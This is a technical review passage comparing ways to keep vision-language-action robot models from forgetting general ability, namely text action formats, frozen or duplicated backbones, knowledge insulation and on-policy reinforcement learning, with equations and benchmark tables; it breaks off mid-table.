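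This is evidence that the format is familiar to Gemma, but it is weak evidence that Gemma can control a robot. A model that predicts a digit but treats all ten as equally likely gives each a probability of 0.1, and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3. Brackets and commas are even easier to predict. Gemma could therefore score between −3 and 0 even if it couldn't locate the pepper. The other format was bound to score badly because Hancock and colleagues chose improbable tokens for it.

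### Whether the text format protects general ability

They then finetuned a second Gemma on commands written with the ten unlikely tokens. It had the same training data and LoRA settings as VLM2VLA, and its subtasks and motion plans were still in English, so the two versions differ only in the symbols used for the digits. The table shows seven of the 12 tests of image understanding.

| Test | Base Gemma | Unlikely tokens | Text |
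|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 46.0 | 45.9 | 42.7 |
| MMStar (visual reasoning) | 46.3 | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| MME (perception and reasoning, in points) | 1182.3 | 1082.2 | 1391.7 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 75.0 | 65.5 | 63.9 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 80.6 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 55.1 | 41.8 | 58.3 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 50.6 | 44.5 | 43.3 |
| Average share of the base score, all 12 tests | 100% | 91% | 96% |

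The text version kept more than 85% of the base model's score on every test, which is very good for a VLA, but little of this is due to the text format. The gap between 91% and 96% comes entirely from MME and ChartQA, and on the other ten tests both versions kept an average of 92%. Answers about charts are often numbers, so the token version may have done badly on ChartQA because it had just learned to write numbers with other symbols.

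*Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* supports Hancock and colleagues' view that most of the protection came from LoRA. In its experiments on visual questions, training fewer parameters or using a low learning rate was enough to prevent forgetting on unfamiliar kinds of images. However, Hancock and colleagues did not finetune all of Gemma's weights on the same data, so their experiment can't establish how much LoRA contributed. They also trained both versions to write plain English and answer questions about images, which may have helped prevent forgetting.

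Comparisons with other VLAs can't show whether writing actions as text preserves general ability, because the models differ in too many other ways. OpenVLA has a different base model from VLM2VLA and a much larger robot dataset. ECoT was finetuned on the same robot dataset as VLM2VLA and also writes out its reasoning, but it shares OpenVLA's base model. Both did very badly on the 12 tests, though some of OpenVLA's scores are hard to interpret. It scored 0 on the English version of MMBench and 43.0 on the Chinese version, which probably reflects the form of its answers more than its knowledge.

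Hancock and colleagues also tested π0.5, which was co-trained by its developers. It scored only 4.6 on DocVQA, so Hancock and colleagues conclude that co-training doesn't guarantee protection. That conclusion is reasonable, but other factors may have lowered the score. π0.5 is a quarter of Gemma's size, and it normally receives images from several cameras, while the tests supplied only one.

### Familiar and unfamiliar robot tasks

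The action format made a larger difference to the robot's performance. Hancock and colleagues ran more than 800 trials on a real arm, with 90 per model for the foreign-language instructions and 30 per model for each of the other tasks. The scores appear to include partial credit, such as for touching a carrot without lifting it.

| Task | OpenVLA | ECoT | Unlikely tokens | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
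| Pick up the carrot | 78 | 52 | 57 | 62 |
| Put the carrot on the yellow plate | 77 | 58 | 43 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the pan, then lift the fish | 49 | 33 | 34 | 51 |
| Pick up the carrot, asked in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi | 1 | 5 | 28 | 53 |
| Pick up the item above Ash Ketchum | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

The first two tasks appear in the training data, and the third combines two familiar tasks. Hancock writes in *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control*, a later article for general readers, that VLM2VLA matches the baselines on standard tasks. It does match ECoT, but it is about 15 points behind OpenVLA on the two simplest tasks. The paper attributes OpenVLA's lead to its larger robot dataset.

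The last two tasks required knowledge that the robot data doesn't contain. In one, the model had to understand an instruction in another language. In the other, it had to recognise a picture of Ash Ketchum, a character from *Pokémon*, and find the object above it. Other objects were on the table, so a robot that grabbed the nearest one would often be wrong. VLM2VLA was clearly the best at both tasks. Some of its plans contained "gajar", the Hindi word for carrot.

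These results are the best evidence that retained knowledge helps a robot with unfamiliar tasks, but they have two weaknesses. First, OpenVLA and ECoT failed almost completely, which fits their loss of general ability, but Hancock and colleagues don't report whether the base model behind both could read Hindi or recognise Ash Ketchum. Second, VLM2VLA had Gemini 2.5 Pro checking its progress.

The comparison with the token version is fairer, and it suggests that something other than retained knowledge explains the difference in performance. The two versions answered questions about images almost equally well, but the token version scored only about half as high on the unfamiliar tasks. Hancock and colleagues conclude that retaining knowledge is necessary but not sufficient, and suspect that the token version fails to connect its knowledge to the unfamiliar symbols for movement. That can't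 be the full explanation, because they report that it also did poorly with foreign-language instructions when planning, before it had written any commands. They don't report repeating the training, so some of the difference could also be variation between runs.

*VLM4VLA* converted a range of vision-language models into VLAs in the same simple way, tested them on three robot benchmarks, and found that a model's general capabilities poorly predicted its success as a robot controller. This is a reason for caution about the value of general ability, but the two findings can both be true, since standard benchmark tasks rarely require knowledge that the demonstrations lack.

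### What the method costs

VLM2VLA can move the gripper and close it but can't rotate it, which rules out tasks such as pouring. Hancock and colleagues left rotation out because Gemini labelled straight movements more reliably.

It is also slow. The model took a median of 6.1 seconds to write a plan and a list of commands on a data-centre GPU, and 48.8 seconds in the slowest case. It made a formatting error and had to try again in about a tenth of cases. The verifier adds further delay.

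The method also depends on a stronger model for labels and verification. Hancock and colleagues trained VLM2VLA on questions about completed subtasks, hoping it would learn to check its own progress, but it never became reliable enough. If the robot needs Gemini 2.5 Pro at every step, it may not also need a 12-billion-parameter model with good general knowledge.

### Later work on text actions

Several later systems still write actions as text but leave out the computationally demanding parts. Goyal and colleagues built VLA-0, which writes only integers, by finetuning all the weights of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. During training, they randomly hid characters of the correct answer so that the model had to use the image instead of continuing a number pattern. VLA-0 succeeded on 94.7% of LIBERO tasks, better than any of the compared models trained on the same robot data, and it could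 control a real arm four times a second. *TokenPB* (2026) describes a hybrid that compresses a sequence of movements and then writes the compressed version as numbers, which shortens the text.

Bare numbers don't always work, however. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained models with the same architecture on the same large collection of robot data, changing only how the backbone represented actions. The version based on VLA-0 learned to predict almost no movement. Their version used short phrases such as "move forward 5 cm". A fixed template produced these phrases from the recorded movement, including rotation, without using Gemini. On three robots absent from the training data, this version succeeded in more than half of the trials, about twice the rate of the best alternative. LAP uses the phrases only in training, and an action expert controls the robot so that it can reach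 25 commands a second.

That comparison isolates the action format well, though three of its authors also worked on VLM2VLA. An independent team, Ishitoya, Siburian and colleagues (2026), reached a similar result with a different design. In *CLAP*, the model briefly describes the overall movement before writing VLA-0's integers. The team finetuned all the weights of a two-billion-parameter Qwen model and varied only the description.

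| Text before the integers | All LIBERO tasks | Long tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| Random words | 79.0 | 67.0 |
| The overall movement in numbers | 88.7 | 74.4 |
| The overall movement in words | 90.8 | 82.0 |

Most of the gain came from stating the overall movement first, although Ishitoya and colleagues credit meaning expressed in natural language. Stating the movement in numbers raised success by 12.8 points, and switching to words added only 2.1 more, mainly on long tasks. The descriptions also seem to speed up learning more than they raise final performance, because the original VLA-0, with far more training, scored higher than any of these models.

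These robot scores don't measure forgetting, but Ishitoya and colleagues also compared their finetuned models with the base model on ordinary questions about 256 images. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models give every next token the same probability and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when their predictions don't overlap. The average was 0.651 for the model trained on bare integers and 0.515 for the one that also wrote descriptions. Both had moved a long way from the base model, even though every token they trained on was ordinary text. Much of the difference between them came from the first model's tendency to answer with digits. Among the 50 tokens to which the base model gave the highest probability, the two finetuned models were equally far from it.

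So writing actions as text doesn't by itself keep a model close to its base when training can change every weight. With LoRA, Gemma kept most of its general ability even when it had to write unfamiliar tokens. This suggests that the size of the update matters more than the action format in preventing forgetting. However, the models differ in size and family, and neither study tried both formats with both kinds of finetuning. Ishitoya and colleagues say it remains unsettled whether CLAP can still answer questions about images.

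## Separating the language model from the action module

Developers can train a separate module to produce the movements, instead of having the language model write actions as text, and restrict which parts of the model that training can change.

Two claims about such designs need separate evidence: that the system still contains an intact language model, and that the action module uses the language model's knowledge. An unmodified chatbot installed on a robot's computer would be intact, but it wouldn't help the robot find a pan if the action module didn't use it.

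### Freezing the whole backbone

The strictest option is to freeze the backbone and train only the action module, which takes the backbone's internal features as input. The backbone then answers questions exactly as the base model does, so there is no forgetting. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) notes that this approach also needs much less memory and training time, because only the action module requires gradients.

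Robots usually perform much worse when the backbone is frozen and only the action module is trained. *CamAct* (2026), which adds training on camera movements from ordinary videos, reports a success rate of 98.1% on LIBERO with its usual training and 75.6% with a frozen backbone. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of several instructions in a row, *VITA-VLA* (2025) reports completing the first task 92.5% of the time with the full method and 45.3% when training only the action module. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues report 0% for a frozen backbone and conclude that pretraining without robot data doesn't produce the features a robot needs.

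Some of these failures may come from the connection between the language model and the action module. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) examined why OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, stops working when its backbone is frozen. OpenVLA-OFT feeds the backbone extra tokens that start as zeros, and freezing the backbone prevents them from changing. *VLA-Adapter* instead inserts trainable tokens that take part in the backbone's attention. The backbone's weights stay unchanged, so removing the tokens restores the base model exactly.

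Freezing only the image encoder has had mixed results. It helped the small VLA that Huang and colleagues tested, but *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) found that freezing the encoder of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its success in SimplerEnv by 40%.

A robot with a frozen backbone therefore contains an intact language model, but that alone doesn't make it a good controller.

### How an action expert produces movements

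Physical Intelligence's π0 model attaches an action expert with 300 million parameters to a backbone whose language model has two billion. The expert outputs 50 future actions at once, which lets π0 control a robot at 10 Hz, compared with 1.3 Hz for π0-FAST, a version that generates its actions as tokens.

The expert learns by flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the current default in frontier systems. Flow matching trains a network to turn random numbers into a plausible movement. Write $a$ for the recorded actions, $\omega$ for random noise of the same size and $\tau$ for a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the actions with the noise, and the expert $v$ learns to predict the direction from the noise to the actions:

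$$a_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v(a_\tau, \tau, \text{backbone features}) - (a - \omega) \big\|^2$$

Suppose the recorded movement is 4 cm and the noise is −2 cm. At $\tau = 0.5$ the mixture is 1 cm, and the target is 4 − (−2) = 6. Moving from 1 at a rate of 6 for the remaining half of the path gives 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, the recorded movement. When controlling a robot, the expert starts from pure noise and takes a few such steps.

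Different noise can lead to different movements, which is useful when a task has several good solutions. If some demonstrations move around a cup on the left and others on the right, a network trained to output a single average movement might hit the cup.

The expert gets its information about the scene through attention. At each layer, every token has a query, a key and a value. Comparing a token's query with the keys of other tokens determines how much of each value the token takes in. Write $b$ for the backbone's tokens and $a$ for the expert's. Leaving out scaling and masks, the two parts compute

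$$H_b = \text{softmax}(Q_b K_b^\top)\,V_b, \qquad H_a = \text{softmax}\big(Q_a\,[K_b; K_a]^\top\big)\,[V_b; V_a]$$

where the square brackets join two lists. The expert uses the backbone's keys and values as well as its own, but the backbone uses nothing from the expert.

### Where the gradient stops

In ordinary training, the flow-matching loss changes the backbone through those shared keys and values. Driess and colleagues propose knowledge insulation, which replaces these keys and values in the expert's formula with $\text{sg}(K_b)$ and $\text{sg}(V_b)$. The stop-gradient operator sg has a derivative of zero but returns its input unchanged, so for any given weights, the robot moves exactly as it would without the operator.

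The effect on training follows from the chain rule. Write $\theta$ for the backbone's weights and $l$ for the layer. The flow-matching loss depends on $\theta$ only through the keys and values that the expert receives, so

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{flow}}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_l \left( \frac{\partial L_{\text{flow}}}{\partial\, \text{sg}(K_b^l)}\,\frac{\partial\, \text{sg}(K_b^l)}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{flow}}}{\partial\, \text{sg}(V_b^l)}\,\frac{\partial\, \text{sg}(V_b^l)}{\partial \theta} \right) = 0$$

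because the second factor in each product is zero. Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, give a longer version of this proof.

In the earlier example of an untrained expert, the backbone received a gradient of (1.5, −6). With the stop-gradient, it receives (0, 0). The expert's own weights still receive (−3, 0), so the expert learns to use the cup signal as it is.

If flow matching were the only loss, the backbone would now be frozen in all but name. Driess and colleagues therefore also train it to predict the same actions as discrete tokens. They use FAST, a tokenizer that compresses each chunk of movements with a discrete cosine transform, the technique behind JPEG images, and then converts the result into tokens. The full loss is

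$$L = L_{\text{tokens}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{flow}}$$

where $L_{\text{tokens}}$ covers both the action tokens and ordinary text, and $\alpha$ can simply be 1 because the two losses train separate sets of weights. The action tokens and the expert's tokens cannot attend to each other, which prevents the expert from copying the answer. In use, the robot skips the action tokens and needs only the expert's output.

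Knowledge insulation prevents only the damage from the expert's gradients, and $L_{\text{tokens}}$ can still change all the backbone's weights. The backbone still learns from narrow robot data to write unfamiliar tokens, and both the narrow data and the unfamiliar tokens can cause forgetting. Driess and colleagues rely on co-training with captions, questions about images and object-location tasks to limit this forgetting. They measured robot performance and did not report how well their models still answered questions.

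### What the original experiments found

The best-known result is that π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance on a table-clearing task. The two losses add about 20% to the compute for each step, so the insulated model still needed only about a sixth of the compute overall.

Most of this speed-up probably comes from the action tokens, since the token-based π0-FAST learned as quickly as the insulated model. Choghari and colleagues credit insulation, but the comparison with π0 doesn't support that, because π0 was trained without action tokens or general data as well as without a stop-gradient.

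In one test of instruction following, a robot had to open a kitchen drawer in an unfamiliar setting and put the right objects inside. The insulated model followed instructions better than both π0 and a model that had action tokens but neither the stop-gradient nor general data. But a model without the stop-gradient could also follow instructions well when its training included general data. General data and the stop-gradient therefore seem to prevent some of the same damage.

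To test generalisation, Driess and colleagues had a mobile robot put away objects that did not appear in its robot data. General data was particularly important in this test. The result is direct evidence that the action module uses knowledge from outside the robot data, which success on familiar tasks couldn't show. It is weaker evidence that pretrained knowledge survived, because the general data included pictures of household objects with their locations marked, and the model may have learned about the new objects from these during the same training run.

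Results on standard benchmarks were less striking. On tabletop tasks with a real robot, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09. On LIBERO's long tasks, the insulated model reached 85.8%, well below OpenVLA-OFT's 94.5%. The company's own tasks had only ten trials per model. Driess and colleagues also acknowledge that the model still sometimes ignores instructions.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, calls this work the clearest controlled result on damage to the backbone. It also says there is only thin evidence that web knowledge survives action training.

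### Adoption and later tests

Developers quickly adopted knowledge insulation. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a later Physical Intelligence model with a four-billion-parameter backbone and an 860-million-parameter expert. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to laboratory robots, first training the backbone on FAST tokens and then attaching an insulated expert.

Choghari and colleagues tested insulation on a two-armed robot, with and without training the model to name its next subtask. The robot succeeded in 28.0% of 150 trials with both methods, 26.0% with insulation alone, 24.7% with subtask training alone, and 17.3% with neither. Insulation therefore added 8.7 points without subtask training and 3.3 points with it, and the smaller difference could easily be chance. The models started from a released version of π0.5, whose expert had presumably already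 been trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of gradients from an expert with random weights.

The most thorough test casts doubt on insulation as a default. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the stop-gradient and the action tokens separately. Hancock was also first author of the VLM2VLA paper. In the table, "coupled" means that the expert's gradients reach the backbone. Driving scores are the average percentage of a route completed in 827 simulated scenes, and robot-arm scores are the average percentage progress on three simulated tasks.

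| Test | Insulated, with tokens | Coupled, with tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, both parts trained together | 60.0 | 70.3 | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Driving, backbone trained first | 64.8 | 64.6 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| Driving, expert trained first | 59.7 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Robot arm, π0.5 design | 19.5 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 32.9 |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 design | 22.0 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 36.5 |

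Blocking the action expert's gradients without training the backbone to predict action tokens gave the worst result in every row of the table, which confirms that the backbone needs some way to learn about actions. Two driving models that Hancock and colleagues list as blocking these gradients, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, don't predict action tokens.

Coupling did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The best driving score came from a coupled model whose expert started with random weights. The same model scored almost eight points lower when the expert was trained first, which suggests that early gradients from an untrained expert did not seriously harm control. *APT* (2026) nevertheless recommends training the expert first, on images and actions with the backbone fixed, and then training the whole model with instructions.

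Insulation didn't clearly protect language either. Hancock and colleagues had each driving model explain its decisions, and a separate classifier compared the explanations with reference answers. When both parts trained together with action tokens, 64.7% of the insulated model's explanations passed, compared with 64.9% of the coupled model's. Without the tokens, the coupled model did better, 63.5% to 56.6%, but the insulated model was slightly ahead under the other two training schedules. All the models had trained on driving explanations and general questions, so the test can't show whether they kept abilities that this training didn't cover.

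There are good reasons not to abandon insulation on this evidence. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once and tested them all in simulation. When one part trained first and the backbone had action tokens, the coupled models also caused more collisions than the insulated ones. Scale may matter too, since a published π0.5 model trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data scored 40.0% on the robot-arm tasks, more than any version in the table. The models in the table's π0.5 row learned mainly from a 350-hour dataset.

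The robotics company X Square Robot also chose coupling. Its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that blocking the expert's gradients made the company's robot perform worse. The company also measured how much each loss contributed to changes in the backbone. After the early stage of training, flow matching contributed only about 5%, and nearly all the rest came from predicting action tokens and ordinary text. If other VLAs are similar, a stop-gradient can prevent only a small part of the later change in the backbone, so any large benefit must come from the beginning of training.

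### A frozen copy beside a trainable one

With TwinBrainVLA, Yu and colleagues tried to keep the language model intact while avoiding the poor control that comes from freezing the only backbone. They start with two identical copies of a vision-language model. One copy, the "left brain", stays frozen. The other, the "right brain", learns to control the robot with access to the frozen copy's features.

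Write $L$ for the frozen copy, $R$ for the trainable one and $d$ for the size of each key. At each layer, the attention outputs are

$$\text{frozen:}\quad \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_L K_L^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_L$$

$$\text{trainable:}\quad \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_R\,[\text{sg}(K_L); K_R]^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) [\text{sg}(V_L); V_R]$$

The frozen copy attends only to itself, so its outputs match the base model's. The trainable copy attends to both copies and passes its final features to a flow-matching expert. Unlike in knowledge insulation, the expert's gradients reach the trainable copy. That copy learns only from robot data and can forget everything else, since the frozen copy keeps the general ability.

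The table gives average success rates on four SimplerEnv tasks. Yu and colleagues built versions from two families of Qwen models.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | Qwen3-VL, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| One trainable backbone | 52.5 | 55.2 |
| Two trainable copies | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| One frozen and one trainable copy | 58.4 | 64.5 |
| One larger trainable backbone (7B or 8B) | 44.8 | 56.3 |

On the 24 RoboCasa tasks, the 4B version of TwinBrainVLA reached 54.6%, compared with 47.8% for a single backbone. The extra parameters alone can't explain these gains, since one 8B backbone did worse in SimplerEnv than two 4B backbones. Freezing one of the two backbones also worked better than training both, by 9.4 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger.

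About two thirds of the 4B model's improvement on SimplerEnv came from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 54.2% to 79.1%. The single 8B backbone reached 87.9% on the same task. LangForce, from an overlapping team, started from the same baseline score and improved slightly more with one backbone instead of two.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the second copy increases the resources needed for training and deployment, but they give no figures. At two bytes per weight, another four billion parameters take about 8 GB of memory. The robot also has to run both copies on every new image, which roughly doubles the backbone's computation. Training takes less than twice the resources, because the frozen copy needs no gradients or optimiser memory. The extra memory and computation are easier to justify if the frozen copy also answers the user's questions.

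The TwinBrainVLA paper also reports an attempt to remove the overhead by training a single backbone to imitate the trainable copy's final features. The single-backbone model reached 58.4% in SimplerEnv, closing about a third of the gap between the ordinary 4B model and TwinBrainVLA. But it no longer contains an intact language model.

### Whether the robot uses the frozen copy's knowledge

TwinBrainVLA contains an intact language model by design, but whether the robot uses that model's knowledge has to be tested. The best evidence that it does is the comparison with two trainable copies, because the architecture is the same and only the freezing differs. Keeping one set of pretrained features unchanged evidently helped. But those features could help with simple things, such as locating the edges of a plate, without the robot using any knowledge that training would otherwise have erased. Freezing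 half the model may also help by reducing overfitting.

Yu and colleagues show attention maps in which the trainable copy attends to the frozen one. The maps confirm that the connection is active but don't show what information passes through it.

Their real-robot experiment comes closer to testing knowledge. They trained a robot arm to put red, green and blue blocks in a box, then asked it to pick up a yellow one.

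| Successes in 30 trials | One backbone | TwinBrainVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours from training | 22 | 28 | 28 |
| Yellow block | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| All four blocks | 0 | 3 | 2 |

TwinBrainVLA succeeded in six more trials than the single backbone on the yellow block, the same margin as on familiar colours. If the frozen copy mainly contributed knowledge of other colours, the margin should have been larger for yellow. These results fit a general improvement in control at least as well as they fit added colour knowledge.

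The VLM2VLA experiments suggest a better test. Yu and colleagues could give the robot instructions in a language that the frozen copy understands but the robot data doesn't contain, or ask for an object next to a picture of a particular cartoon character. They could compare TwinBrainVLA with the version that has two trainable copies. A much larger gap on these tasks than on familiar ones would be good evidence that the robot uses the frozen copy's knowledge.

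## Learning from the model's own attempts

Developers can change the examples a model learns from instead of freezing its weights. In on-policy training, the model attempts a task. A program or a person then scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most reinforcement learning of language models works this way.

Imitation uses a fixed set of demonstrations instead. Write $x$ for the situation, $y$ for an output and $\pi$ for the model's probabilities. The two losses are

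$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad L_{\text{on-policy}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the advantage $A$ is positive for attempts that score above the average for that situation and negative for those below it. Imitation raises the probability of a demonstrated action even if the model would almost never have chosen it. On-policy training can only strengthen actions that the model already tries sometimes.

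### Two solutions at different distances

Suppose a user asks a household robot for something to drink from. A mug or a glass will do, but a plate won't. The table gives the probabilities for the base model and two trained policies.

| Action | Base model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the mug | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Take the glass | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Take the plate | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

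Both policies succeed 95% of the time. KL divergence measures how far each has moved from the base model:

$$\text{KL}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{policy}) = \sum_y \text{base}(y)\,\ln\frac{\text{base}(y)}{\text{policy}(y)}$$

For policy A this is

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.76} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.19} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} \approx 0.83$$

and for policy B it is about 1.49. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives different values, 0.49 for A and 1.57 for B, but A is closer either way.

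If the people who recorded the demonstrations always took the glass, imitating them would teach the model something like policy B. Rewarding it for any usable container would lead to something closer to policy A, since the model already takes the mug more often.

### Less forgetting with reinforcement learning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this difference affects forgetting. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, trying dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning. Scores on six general tests barely changed as the model improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised finetuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. The worked solutions used for supervised finetuning on mathematics and chemistry came from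 other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so they probably included many answers that Qwen would rarely have written.

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs and learns from failures. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of these two factors.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
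|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | Supervised finetuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |
| The model's own attempts | 1–0 Reinforce: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

SimPO trains a model to prefer correct answers over another model's incorrect ones, while 1–0 Reinforce trains only on the model's own correct answers. 1–0 Reinforce caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that also makes wrong answers less likely. The benefit therefore came from on-policy sampling, in which the model being trained generates the answers, and not from learning from failures.

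They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. This required far more training runs than were practical with language models, so they pretrained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then finetuned it on digits alone. The finetuning task was to label an even digit with any even digit and an odd digit with any odd one. A quadratic function of the KL divergence from the base model on this task explained 96% of the variation in lost accuracy on clothing (R² = 0.96). The same curve fitted both supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning.

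For the language models, R² was 0.71. That is still a strong relationship, but the 0.96 applies only to the toy task.

Measures of how far the weights moved predicted forgetting less well. The Fisher-weighted distance, which is essentially what EWC penalises, had an R² of 0.58 in the toy task. This may help explain why EWC's results vary so much, although a measure that predicts forgetting poorly can still be a useful penalty.

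Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed the set of correct digit labels closest to the base model's own predictions. Supervised finetuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitation can therefore preserve old abilities if the demonstrations are close enough to what the model would have done.

### Why on-policy training stays close

Suppose the base model in the drinking example makes 100 attempts. It takes the mug 40 times, the glass 10 times and the plate 50 times. Discarding the failures leaves 80% mugs and 20% glasses. Of all policies that always succeed, the one with these proportions is closest to the base model, as measured by $\text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{base})$.

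To see why, write $p$ for the base model, $S$ for the set of successful actions and $p(\cdot \mid S)$ for the base model's distribution after discarding failures. For any policy $q$ that always succeeds,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$. Here the minimum is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Always taking the glass would give −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

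When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each policy-gradient step moves the model towards its own successful attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always succeed.

Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The proof also assumes that each update nearly matches the filtered distribution, but a real update moves only part of the way there. In the example, the model would practise taking the mug four times as often as the glass, so the mug's share could grow beyond 80%. The theorem explains why the model tends to stay close, but doesn't guarantee that it finds the closest solution.

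It also doesn't explain why moving away from the base model on one task should damage performance on another. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still can't explain the mechanism.

### A weaker correlation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than SPA, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on one task at a time, then tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

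| Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Their reinforcement learning included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference in most cases. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they conclude that the protection comes mainly from on-policy data.

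They found only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between KL divergence and forgetting. Its square, 0.27, isn't directly comparable with the 0.96, which comes from a curve fitted to a single toy task. The 0.52 combines 18 results from three tasks with very different ranges of KL divergence, which never exceeded 49 after training on general knowledge but reached 1,255 after training on arithmetic puzzles. Correlations calculated from the published figures for each task separately are 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both general knowledge and arithmetic. Each rests on only six results, but they suggest that combining the tasks hid much of the relationship.

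KL divergence still predicted poorly which kind of supervised finetuning caused more forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds, one using answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one using correct answers that the model had written before finetuning. In four of six comparisons, the version with the higher KL divergence from the base model forgot less. Some of this could be measurement error, since they estimated each divergence from 100 examples.

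The results of training on the model's own earlier answers are harder to explain. These answers are samples from the base model with the failures removed, and *RL's Razor* argues that sampling this way gives the successful policy closest to the base model. Yet the one-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own general-knowledge answers, compared with 28.9 points after training on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after reinforcement learning. Training on its own answers also moved it almost ten times as far from the base model as reinforcement learning did.

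A likely reason is that the answers were fixed. The training set had at most five per question, and the model went through it twice, so it could start to memorise their exact wording. Training on fixed answers also keeps changing the weights once every attempt succeeds, when on-policy updates would average out to zero. Generating new answers at the start of each pass prevented most of the forgetting, which fits this explanation, and it takes less compute than generating them at every step.

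Chen and colleagues also simulated the process with simple bell curves. Even on-policy training began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model initially did. Robot control is such a task for a model that has only written text.

### Starting from demonstrations

A model that almost never succeeds learns little from reinforcement learning. In GRPO, for example, it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If its success rate is $p$, all attempts in a group of eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$.

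| Success rate | Chance that all eight attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% |
| 3.2% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

The 3.2% is Gemini Flash-Lite's success rate in SIMA 2's games before gameplay training, and the 30% is GPT-6 Astra's on simulated robot tasks under fairly realistic conditions. Both are averages, so the chance of success would vary by task. Still, the strongest general models could probably start reinforcement learning without demonstrations, while the small models that run on robots usually can't.

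Developers therefore tend to train small VLAs on demonstrations first, and the models lose much of their language ability at this stage. Reinforcement learning then keeps the model close to its starting point, which by then is a robot controller that may no longer be able to answer questions.

In the robot experiment in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained OpenVLA to pick up a can and measured how much it forgot about opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning preserved the drawer skills better than imitation did. The experiment is a limited test of whether reinforcement learning also preserves language ability, because OpenVLA had little left to preserve.

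### VLAs that learn one task after another

Hu, Shim and colleagues (*Simple Recipe Works*, 2026) trained VLAs with reinforcement learning on a series of robot tasks, without replaying data from earlier ones. They first finetuned each VLA on a small number of demonstrations and chose tasks it could already do some of the time. The main experiments used OpenVLA-OFT with LoRA. The table gives results on five LIBERO Spatial tasks. Forgetting is the average drop in success rate from just after the model learned a task to the end of the series.

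| Version | Success on the five tasks | Forgetting | Success on five untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
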